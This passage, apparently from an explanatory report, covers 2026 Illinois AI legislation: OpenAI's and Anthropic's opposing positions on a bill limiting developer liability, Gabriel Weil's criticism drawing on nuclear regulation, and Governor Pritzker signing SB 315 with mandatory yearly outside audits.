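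Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI testified in support of the Illinois bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, who had thought SB 1047 too lenient, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". He had worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

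Supporters of liability limits can cite nuclear power, where American law combines strict liability with industry insurance pools and government help for the largest accidents. Weil replied, according to PPC Land, that nuclear plants are also subject to strict safety regulation, and that experts broadly agree on what it should require. AI has neither the regulation nor the agreement, so removing liability would take away one of the few reasons companies have to worry about extreme risks.

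Cunningham said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the bill's liability protection and had only been silent about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a different bill, SB 315, which largely copies California's SB 53 but adds mandatory yearly outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).
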